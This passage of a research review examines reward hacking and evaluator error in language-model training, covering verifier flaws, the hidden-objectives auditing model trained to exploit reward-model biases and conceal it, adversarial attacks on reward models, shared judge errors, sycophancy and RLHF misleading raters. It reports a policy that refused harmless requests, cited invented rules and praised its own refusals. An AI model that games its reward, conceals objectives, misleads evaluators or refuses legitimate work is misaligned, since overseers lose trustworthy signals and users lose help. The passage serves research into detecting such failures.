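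The verifier's overall error rate poorly predicts how well the trained model performs. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward pushed their answers consistently in one direction. The effect of an error also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word, which ruined the other models, had no effect on it.

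Systematic false negatives were mostly harmless because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Random errors were not always harmless, as OLMo's 80.0% shows. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and also concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, with exceptions. In one of those studies, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's score by less than four percentage points, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

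A policy that has learned a trigger earns nearly the maximum reward, so its training looks successful from the reward alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during this kind of training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Their correction relies on audits that check some answers independently. Egashira and colleagues similarly switched to the exact verifier for some training steps. Using it every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step.

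### Does exploitation spread to other biases?

A policy that learns to exploit some biases might also exploit others that training never rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit a list of reward-model biases and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model to test auditing methods. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model.

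Sheshadri and colleagues first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing 52 biases. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. They then had the model write several answers to each prompt, sometimes with instructions to maximise a reward model's score. The reward for each answer was the number of listed biases it applied, as counted by a classifier. Finally, they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

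Sheshadri and colleagues held five biases out of this last stage by removing every example in which their classifier found that one of the five applied or could have applied. DPO still increased the model's exploitation of those five as well as the others, whereas training the model to imitate high-reward answers reduced its exploitation of the held-out biases. They suggest that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Imitating those examples would teach the model not to apply the bias. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so if neither applies the held-out bias, the model learns nothing about it from the pair.

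The rewarded examples did not include the five biases, but the model had read about them in the documents. For a stricter test, the researchers put news articles in the prompt, one of which described a new preference. Llama was only slightly more likely to follow the preference when the article attributed it to reward models rather than to, for example, a mathematician, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In a version built on Anthropic's Haiku model, that difference grew by 11 percentage points during training.

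These experiments don't show whether a policy would find the biases through ordinary training, because the documents described them in advance. They are closer than CHERRL to adversarial Goodhart in the narrow sense, because the policy may have learned a general aim of exploiting reward models, though the evidence for such an aim is weak in the Llama version.

### When correcting one bias creates another problem

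Developers often respond to a known bias by correcting the reward. Reward models tend to favour long answers, for example, so a developer might subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this correction on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was

reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where tokens are the words and word fragments that the model writes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers trained four policies at each of three values of λ. They then tested accuracy on open-ended trivia questions and on a multiple-choice exam, and asked the policies how confident they were in their trivia answers.

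| | Length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Trivia accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| λ = 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| λ = 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| λ = 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policies became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the difference. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the policy makes up for the lost reward by exploiting another bias. A policy under pressure to be brief might drop its caveats, because they add words and reward models tend to rate confident answers more highly.

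The paper's interpretation emphasizes confidence more than its results justify. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.24 without the penalty and 0.43 with the penalty at λ = 8. Only 0.04 of that 0.19 increase came from higher confidence, and the other 0.15 came from more wrong answers. The experiment doesn't establish that greater confidence caused the errors.

Researchers commonly test such corrections on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. They may check that the corrected reward no longer favours length on this set and still ranks better answers higher. These checks can't reveal substitution, because the effect of training depends on how often the starting policy writes each kind of answer, and the audit set doesn't contain that information.

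Suppose a corrected reward gives confident wrong answers one point more than careful answers. If training with a KL penalty of strength β reaches its optimum, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, confident wrong answers gain by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to careful ones. A policy that starts out writing them 1% of the time ends at 7%, and one that starts at 40% ends at 83%. Every score computed from the reward and the audit set is the same in both cases, because neither the reward nor the audit set has changed.

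Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing four starting policies for which every possible audit score is identical, even if the auditors know the true reward of each audited answer. After training, one correction succeeds, a second succeeds but increases a different bias, a third increases a different bias without improving the true reward, and a fourth lowers the true reward without affecting the other biases. Telling these outcomes apart requires training policies with and without the correction, then comparing their true reward and other biases. None of the 30 published works on bias mitigation the researchers surveyed reported all of this.

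### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Experimenters can plant only errors they can describe. The comparison that Lamparth and colleagues recommend has the same restriction, because someone must list the biases to measure. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A policy that shifted to an unlisted bias could still pass.

Planted errors are also unusually easy to separate from the rest of the reward. In CHERRL, a policy can gain 0.5 points by appending one sentence to an otherwise unchanged answer, and the experimenters can subtract that bonus to recover the clean score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied judge errors that nobody had planted. The judges gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met, for claims it never stated, and for content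 that was only on a related topic. Experimenters can't correct such errors by subtracting a fixed bonus, and a policy may exploit them through changes that also make its answers somewhat better.

Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers may have several interacting flaws, some of which depend on the question. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts the errors they injected with the false positives of a test suite already in use. CHERRL also plants only one bias per run, so it can't show whether exploiting one bias makes a policy more or less likely to exploit another.

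The clean score in CHERRL is only as accurate as the judge that produces it, and judges vary widely. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared five judges with the majority vote of three stronger ones, the share of medical criteria the five wrongly credited ranged from 4% to 37%. To check CHERRL's judge, two of the paper's authors scored answers from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, about the size of the score gap that marks the onset of hacking.

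Random differences of that size would mostly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent preference would not. The two authors also used the same rubrics as the judge, so their check could not reveal a flaw in the rubrics. The clean score is part of the reward, so training also pushes the policy to exploit any mistakes in that score. Exploiting them would raise the clean and proxy scores together, and the curves would look like real improvement.

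## How do learned reward models fail when their mistakes are searched for?

Learned reward models and judges also have flaws that nobody planted. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one after a training run collapsed. Their judge, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, compared a policy's answers with reference solutions. The judge kept marking the answers correct even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained little more than a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution.

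The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty answers, including punctuation marks and a blank space, paired with questions from five datasets. The accuracy figures below come from VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges recognise correct answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers (%) | Near-empty answers accepted, average (%) | Highest rate for one answer on one dataset (%) |
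|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

A judge can be this accurate and still fail this badly because accuracy is an average over the answers in a test. If one test answer in 10,000 were near-empty and a judge got all of those wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Training data can leave such errors uncorrected too. Suppose nearly all the tidy answers in the data are correct. A network could learn either to check the steps or to recognise tidiness, and both rules would fit the data about equally well. They would differ only on kinds of answers that the data lacks, such as tidy nonsense.

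Zhao and colleagues also removed the question from the prompt, so the judge received only the answer and the reference. On grade-school arithmetic, the larger Qwen judge then accepted none of the near-empty answers, down from 88%. Perhaps it had been checking whether the reference solved the problem and had mostly ignored the policy's answer.

### What a search finds that sampling misses

Random sampling rarely turns up such errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) searched 174,760 answers that a small Qwen model gave to mathematics problems for 14 kinds of worthless answer, and found 19 such answers. At that rate, a training run with 256 answers per step would produce about one worthless answer every 36 steps. Their policy never learned to exploit a judge from such a low starting rate, so they raised the rate by adding worthless answers to the data for an earlier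 stage of training.

They predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts them.

For example, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance.

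All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Training again compared answers in groups, here of eight, and scored each answer by how many standard deviations its reward was above the group's average. A worthless answer scores about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight to earn a reward, but only about 0.5 if six of the eight earn one. Training therefore reinforces it much less in the second case.

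Ordinary training is therefore a weak search, because the policy must stumble on an error before training can reinforce it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, aimed the search at errors directly. They trained a policy to maximise

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from a second reward model. They set λ between 8 and 12, so the policy gained most from answers that the second model rated very low. The formula applied only while R₁ stayed above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Answers below that threshold earned much less.

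The researchers first ran this search in a gold-model testbed, against two eight-billion-parameter proxies that differed only in their random seed. A search succeeded if the proxy scored the answer above the starting policy's average while the gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below it. They then attacked three leading reward models, where a search succeeded if the reward model scored the search's answer above another answer that people preferred. For comparison, they trained ordinary policies for three times as long as it took to get the best results.

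| Reward model under attack | Who checked the answers | Success of ordinary over-training (%) | Success of deliberate search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy in the testbed | Gold model | 1 | 100 |
| Skywork 27B | People | 20 | 100 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | People | 24 | 83 |
| Nemotron 340B | People | 18 | 79 |

People checked only about 50 answers per method, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The over-trained policies in the testbed often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Deliberate search found much stranger errors, which differed by reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation.

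These attacks transferred weakly or not at all to the other reward models, partly because the method rewards disagreement between two models and so can't find an error that both make. Searches can also improve on hand-written lists. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports false-positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 pairings of judge and dataset, compared with 54–72% for a hand-written list.

### Retraining on the errors found

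One remedy is to add the errors to the reward model's training data. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a solution, labelled "incorrect". The judge then accepted almost none of their ten near-empty answers, none of which were in its training data. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs per round. After two rounds their search no longer worked, and policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to guide the search for answers it misjudges, then train it on those answers.

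But a reward model that resists one search may not resist another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* finds that current methods often fail to generalise across attacks. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found a similar problem in ordinary policy training. One of their policies wrote replies for a counsellor, and its reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. When the policy was trained on that reward alone, its score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to 3.39, while its reward kept rising. Language models graded the benchmark, and three different graders agreed on the decline.

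The paper's method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 answers with their reward scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a rule describing each one. A judge checks every answer against the current rules, and the answer loses 0.5 points for each rule it breaks. Over 200 steps, the method produced 20 rules for counselling, against habits such as asking several questions at once or explaining at length why a technique works. The benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84.

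The researchers then used those 20 habits to repair the reward model. They paired high-scoring answers that broke no rule with answers to the same prompts that broke at least one, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so before retraining. The new model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, almost the same as the old model's 78.48%. A policy trained on the new model hacked it again, mostly through different habits, and its benchmark score rose and fell as before. This is one retrained model on one task, so we can't tell from it how many rounds of repair would be enough.

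### Which mechanism is this?

Gibberish and near-empty answers look like extremal errors, because the reward models had probably seen very few answers like them. Bukharin and colleagues' proxies behaved as this explanation predicts. Their measure of disagreement between the two proxies had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on answers from the search. Models trained on the same data should disagree more on answers unlike that data, although the search had also selected answers for this disagreement.

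The counselling habits fit the extremal explanation less well. Under the original reward model, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A single such reply is ordinary, and Baldo and colleagues say that the harm comes from repetition. In their creative-writing task, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect this repetition, so this is partly a scope error. It is also a causal error if adding the habit to an ordinary answer raises the score without improving the answer.

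The errors are adversarial in the search sense, but ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain why hacking returned after the repair. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit with a fixed rule, and the policy learned another. In three of the four, exposure correctly predicted which exploit it would learn. A policy can move to the next available flaw in this way without representing the evaluator, so the return of hacking doesn't show that the policy was an adversary with its own goals.

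Researchers could separate these explanations with experiments. They could collect random answers as unlike the training data as the exploit is. If the reward model misjudged most of them, distance from the data would explain the failure. If it judged nearly all of them correctly, the exploit would be an isolated error that only a search is likely to find. To test for a causal error, researchers could insert the suspected feature into ordinary answers and compare the reward model's scores before and after.

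Researchers could test whether a policy aims at its evaluator by telling it that a different evaluator will grade the same task. A policy that represented its evaluator might switch to an exploit that suited the new one without further training, whereas a policy that had only learned a habit would keep that habit. The news-article test by Sheshadri and colleagues was a step in this direction, but it gave only weak evidence of such an aim. In Baldo and colleagues' writing task, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Naming the forum could be another learned habit, since the forum is not the evaluator.

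### Errors that judges share

If judges made independent mistakes, a panel of them would catch most of these errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives an effective number of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5.

The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that the best single judge did better than a panel.

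Optimising against a model's verdicts can make it accept more wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model answered arithmetic problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was trained on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers more often, with Llama's rate rising from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%.

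A panel that required all three judges to agree accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel's rate would be the product of their separate rates, which is 24% before training and 47% afterwards. So the judges shared many mistakes from the start, and training also raised each judge's own error rate. Lack of ability wasn't the cause, because the Qwen judge accepted only 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing.

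Judges can also share a mistake about ordinary answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Under strict settings, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, and the two policies trained on it stopped answering questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Finding this error required no search, because the answers were neither strange nor far from the training data.

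### Would the gold model notice?

Attacks on Bukharin and colleagues' proxy had a 100% success rate, which shows that the proxies in gold-model testbeds have the same kind of vulnerability as real reward models. Ordinary optimisation rarely reached those errors, so a normal run in such a testbed would show little sign of them. The gold model gave the answers low scores, but the experiment counted an attack as successful only if it did. That gold model, Llama-Nemotron 70B, was also one of three reward models the researchers later attacked directly. People judged 83% of the answers found against it to be worse than the alternative. A much larger Llama judge gave the same verdict in only 24% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 71%. The Llama judge may have shared some of Llama-Nemotron's errors.

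*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a testbed in which the gold model did not detect the failure at all. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and its scores were used to train smaller Qwen judges. When policies were trained on judges that scored without reasoning first, the gold score followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling, but it kept rising when the judges reasoned before scoring.

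The researchers read 100 answers from one such policy and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. In every answer, it refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule against it, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge still gave high scores when the researchers added warnings to its instructions. GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate creative-writing benchmark, preferred the policy's answers to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

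The Qwen judges behind this result had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, while other reasoning judges learned from the scores alone. At four billion parameters, the two kinds agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet policies trained with the scores-only judges produced ordinary reward hacking, which the gold judge penalised. Copying the gold judge more closely may have passed on its weaknesses too, so that neither the proxy nor the gold judge could be used to detect the other's mistakes. Zhou's arithmetic task avoided this problem because the final check was an exact match with the correct answer. Creative writing has no such check, and Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the failure only by reading the answers.

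## Can human gold labels reveal human mistakes?

Language models gave high scores to a policy that had stopped doing its tasks, but researchers noticed the problem once they read its answers. People could therefore catch such failures if they replaced the gold model. But people also approve bad answers, and if their labels are the gold standard, those approvals count as correct.

Let T be the score an answer deserves under the intended objective, H the score that human labels give it, and P the proxy's score. Then

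P − T = (P − H) + (H − T).

The first term on the right is the fitting error, and the second is the evaluator error. A testbed that uses H as its gold standard measures the fitting error and sets the evaluator error to zero. Gao and colleagues used a reward model that had itself learned from human labels. If G is that model's score, the sum has three terms:

P − T = (P − G) + (G − H) + (H − T).

Their experiment measured only P − G.

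The scores below are invented. They show that the two errors can partly cancel.

| Answer | T | H | P | Fitting error (P − H) | Evaluator error (H − T) | Total error (P − T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with caveats | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wrong but confident | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

A policy that maximises this proxy writes gibberish, and the human score of 0 exposes the failure. Suppose the designers then collect more labels until P equals H for every answer. The policy now gives the confident wrong answer. The fitting error is zero and the human score is the highest available, but the true score is only 0.2. The closer fit makes the policy worse than if the designers had corrected only the score for gibberish. The policy would then have given the correct answer, because the original proxy scored that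 answer above the confident wrong one.

The main limitation of Gao and colleagues' study is that it omits evaluator error. As an example of this error, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

Taking the majority vote of more raters reduces random mistakes but reinforces a misconception that most raters share. Suppose each rater independently picks the worse of two answers 30% of the time. A majority of five raters then picks it 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2%. But if 60% of raters hold the same misconception about a question, a majority of five gets it wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%.

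A reward model doesn't take a majority vote, but it inherits shared mistakes too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for a reward model with unlimited labels and enough capacity to fit them. They consider prompts in which the user has a false belief, and compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the mistake. The learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the raters' log-odds of preferring agreement, averaged over such pairs, are positive. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in every pair, the log-odds are

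log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41,

and agreement earns 0.41 more reward than correction. Further labels only make that estimate more precise.

The average can also hide a common mistake. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The log-odds for that pair are −4.6, which brings the average across all ten pairs down to about −0.1. The learned reward slightly favours correction, even though most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. To predict what a reward model will learn, researchers therefore need to know how strongly raters lean each way, as well as how often they are wrong.

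Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common as n grew, and on the others it became rarer.

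This result doesn't show that raters caused the problem. Comparison with a known true answer gives only the total error, P − T. The reward model could score agreement too highly because raters did, or because it predicts their judgments incorrectly. Separating these causes requires human judgments of the same answers.

### What raters get wrong

Confident writing can mislead raters in a consistent direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either assertive or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers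 with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer.

The instructions changed the tone directly, so this is good evidence that tone causes rating errors. A policy that learns to sound sure can earn better ratings without being right more often. Hosking and colleagues also found that factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did, so a reward model trained on those scores would favor accuracy only weakly.

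Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from 23 features of the answers. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

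In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for the harder misconceptions.

Raters' preference for agreement isn't an error if the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to classify each user's claim as well as the answers. They studied HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users who submit a prompt and compare two models' answers, while Community Alignment collects the choices of annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which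 the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found may therefore have been appropriate. The last row suggests that evaluator error depends on who is rating and what they think their task is. Arena users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. The classifier stands in for T here. It matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples, so a gap as small as −2.3 could come from its mistakes.

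Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer an answer that repeats it. The Arena result fits this conjecture, though the datasets differ in other ways. If the conjecture is right, Sharma and colleagues' second experiment may have understated the problem, because its raters were not the people who held the misconceptions.

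### Can training teach a policy to mislead its raters?

A policy might also learn to make its wrong answers harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests this in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by separately measuring correctness (T), human approval (H) and the training reward (P).

In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. The proxy was a reward model trained on either Chatbot Arena votes or people's judgements of similar arguments.

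In the other task, a model wrote programs. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The true score required a program to pass every test in a set that averaged 34 tests. The proxy, which checked only the two easiest tests, correlated better with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than the true score did (0.49).

| | Questions, Arena reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
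|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training (%) | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after (%) | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely improved, while *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the experiment where approval rose by 9.4. Average evaluator error is average approval minus average correctness, so on these figures it grew by about 11 points.

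These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

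The increases in the table are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The error rates before training are still informative because they don't depend on the faulty runs. Evaluators with three minutes to check a long passage did only slightly better than guessing between two answers, which would give an error rate of 50%.

Language models can also mislead people when instructed to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz with known answers while a persuader tried to influence them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered them to wrong answers more often than human persuaders with a financial incentive did, though people still resisted in most cases. Raters can evidently be persuaded of falsehoods, but the study doesn't test whether training on their approval teaches a policy to do this.

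### Finding a standard outside the labels

An experiment can expose evaluator error only if its source of T doesn't repeat the raters' mistakes. Wen and colleagues used tasks with independent answers, and their design remains useful even though their training was faulty. It takes a lot of work at first, because someone has to write the tests or study the passages, but a computer can then score any number of outputs. The method doesn't work for tasks such as general advice or creative writing, which have no answer key. It can also leave out part of the task. Wen and colleagues scored the policy's choice but not its argument, so a correct choice supported by invented evidence counted as a full success.

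A testbed can sometimes use an outcome instead of an answer key to determine the true reward. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop in which a chatbot advises a customer on three products. The chatbot knows all the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product that lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 gives 0.8.

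Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given immediately after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They then assigned each of 200 people to use one of the two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
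| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Customers gave the two chatbots indistinguishable immediate ratings, although one chatbot left people worse off than buying nothing. Customers' restricted view of the products caused some of this error. The study shows that people's immediate ratings can miss a large loss of utility. It does not show that training on those ratings would have caused the loss, because the ratings used in training came from a language model. Outcomes are also hard to use when they take years to appear or depend on many other events.

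Experts can check non-experts' work on tasks without an answer key, as Hosking and colleagues did. This takes a lot of skilled time, so they checked only a sample. They acknowledge that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased. Experts also can't expose a mistake their whole field shares, or settle questions on which they disagree.

A third method is to give raters more time or better tools and compare their new labels with the old ones. Sharma and colleagues withheld the internet to imitate raters working outside their expertise. Repeating their comparisons with a search engine would show how many mistakes a quick check removes. But this measures the difference between hurried and careful raters, and careful raters may still be wrong. Extra time helps little if the facts are unavailable or the work is beyond the rater's understanding.

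The time human labelling takes also limits how much of an optimisation curve researchers can measure. At three minutes each, the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' dataset would take people 5,000 hours to label. Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours and compared policies only before and after training, so it could not show when during training approval and correctness began to diverge.

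### Do relative comparisons avoid the problem?

Defenders of gold-model studies can reply that the studies don't need exact true scores. Researchers mostly use them to compare methods, such as large and small proxies or one proxy and an ensemble, and an error that affects both methods equally cancels out. Let E_A and E_B be the average evaluator error on the answers of policies A and B. Then

T_A − T_B = (H_A − H_B) − (E_A − E_B).

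The gold standard ranks the policies correctly as long as the difference in evaluator error is too small to reverse the difference in gold score.

The reply is clearly right about an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that pairwise labels can identify only differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A preference for confident or agreeable answers is different, because a policy can increase its reward by writing that way.

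Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula shows how a comparison can survive in one form and fail in another. Recall that d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and that larger proxies have a smaller β. Take α = 1, with β = 0.2 for a small proxy and 0.1 for a large one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that evaluator error grows as 0.1d² with either proxy. The true scores are then

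d − 0.3d² for the small proxy, and

d − 0.2d² for the large one.

At any given distance, the large proxy is better, as the gold scores indicate. But a researcher would normally stop each run where its gold score peaks.

| At the gold peak | Small proxy | Large proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Gold score | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Evaluator error | 0.625 | 2.50 |
| True score | 0.625 | 0 |

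The large proxy now has twice the gold score but no improvement in true score. It allows more optimisation before the gold score falls, and the extra optimisation goes into exploiting the evaluator. A gold-model study can therefore support the claim that one proxy has less fitting error than another, yet still mislead readers about which policy to use or when to stop optimising.

Comparisons between optimisation methods carry a similar risk. Sharma and colleagues tracked how often a model repeated users' mistaken attributions of poems. These errors became more common during reinforcement learning but less common with best-of-n sampling against the same reward model. The two experiments started from different policies, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Still, we can't safely assume that evaluator error cancels out when two methods are compared.

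Researchers can check the assumption without finding the true score of every answer. They could sample each policy's outputs on tasks with independent answers, have people rate them, and estimate E_A − E_B directly. The sample would need to be fairly large. With 250 outputs per policy and raters who are wrong about 45% of the time, the standard error of the difference could reach six percentage points. A study of that size could miss a change as large as the 11 points in Wen and colleagues' figures.

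## What if the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did?

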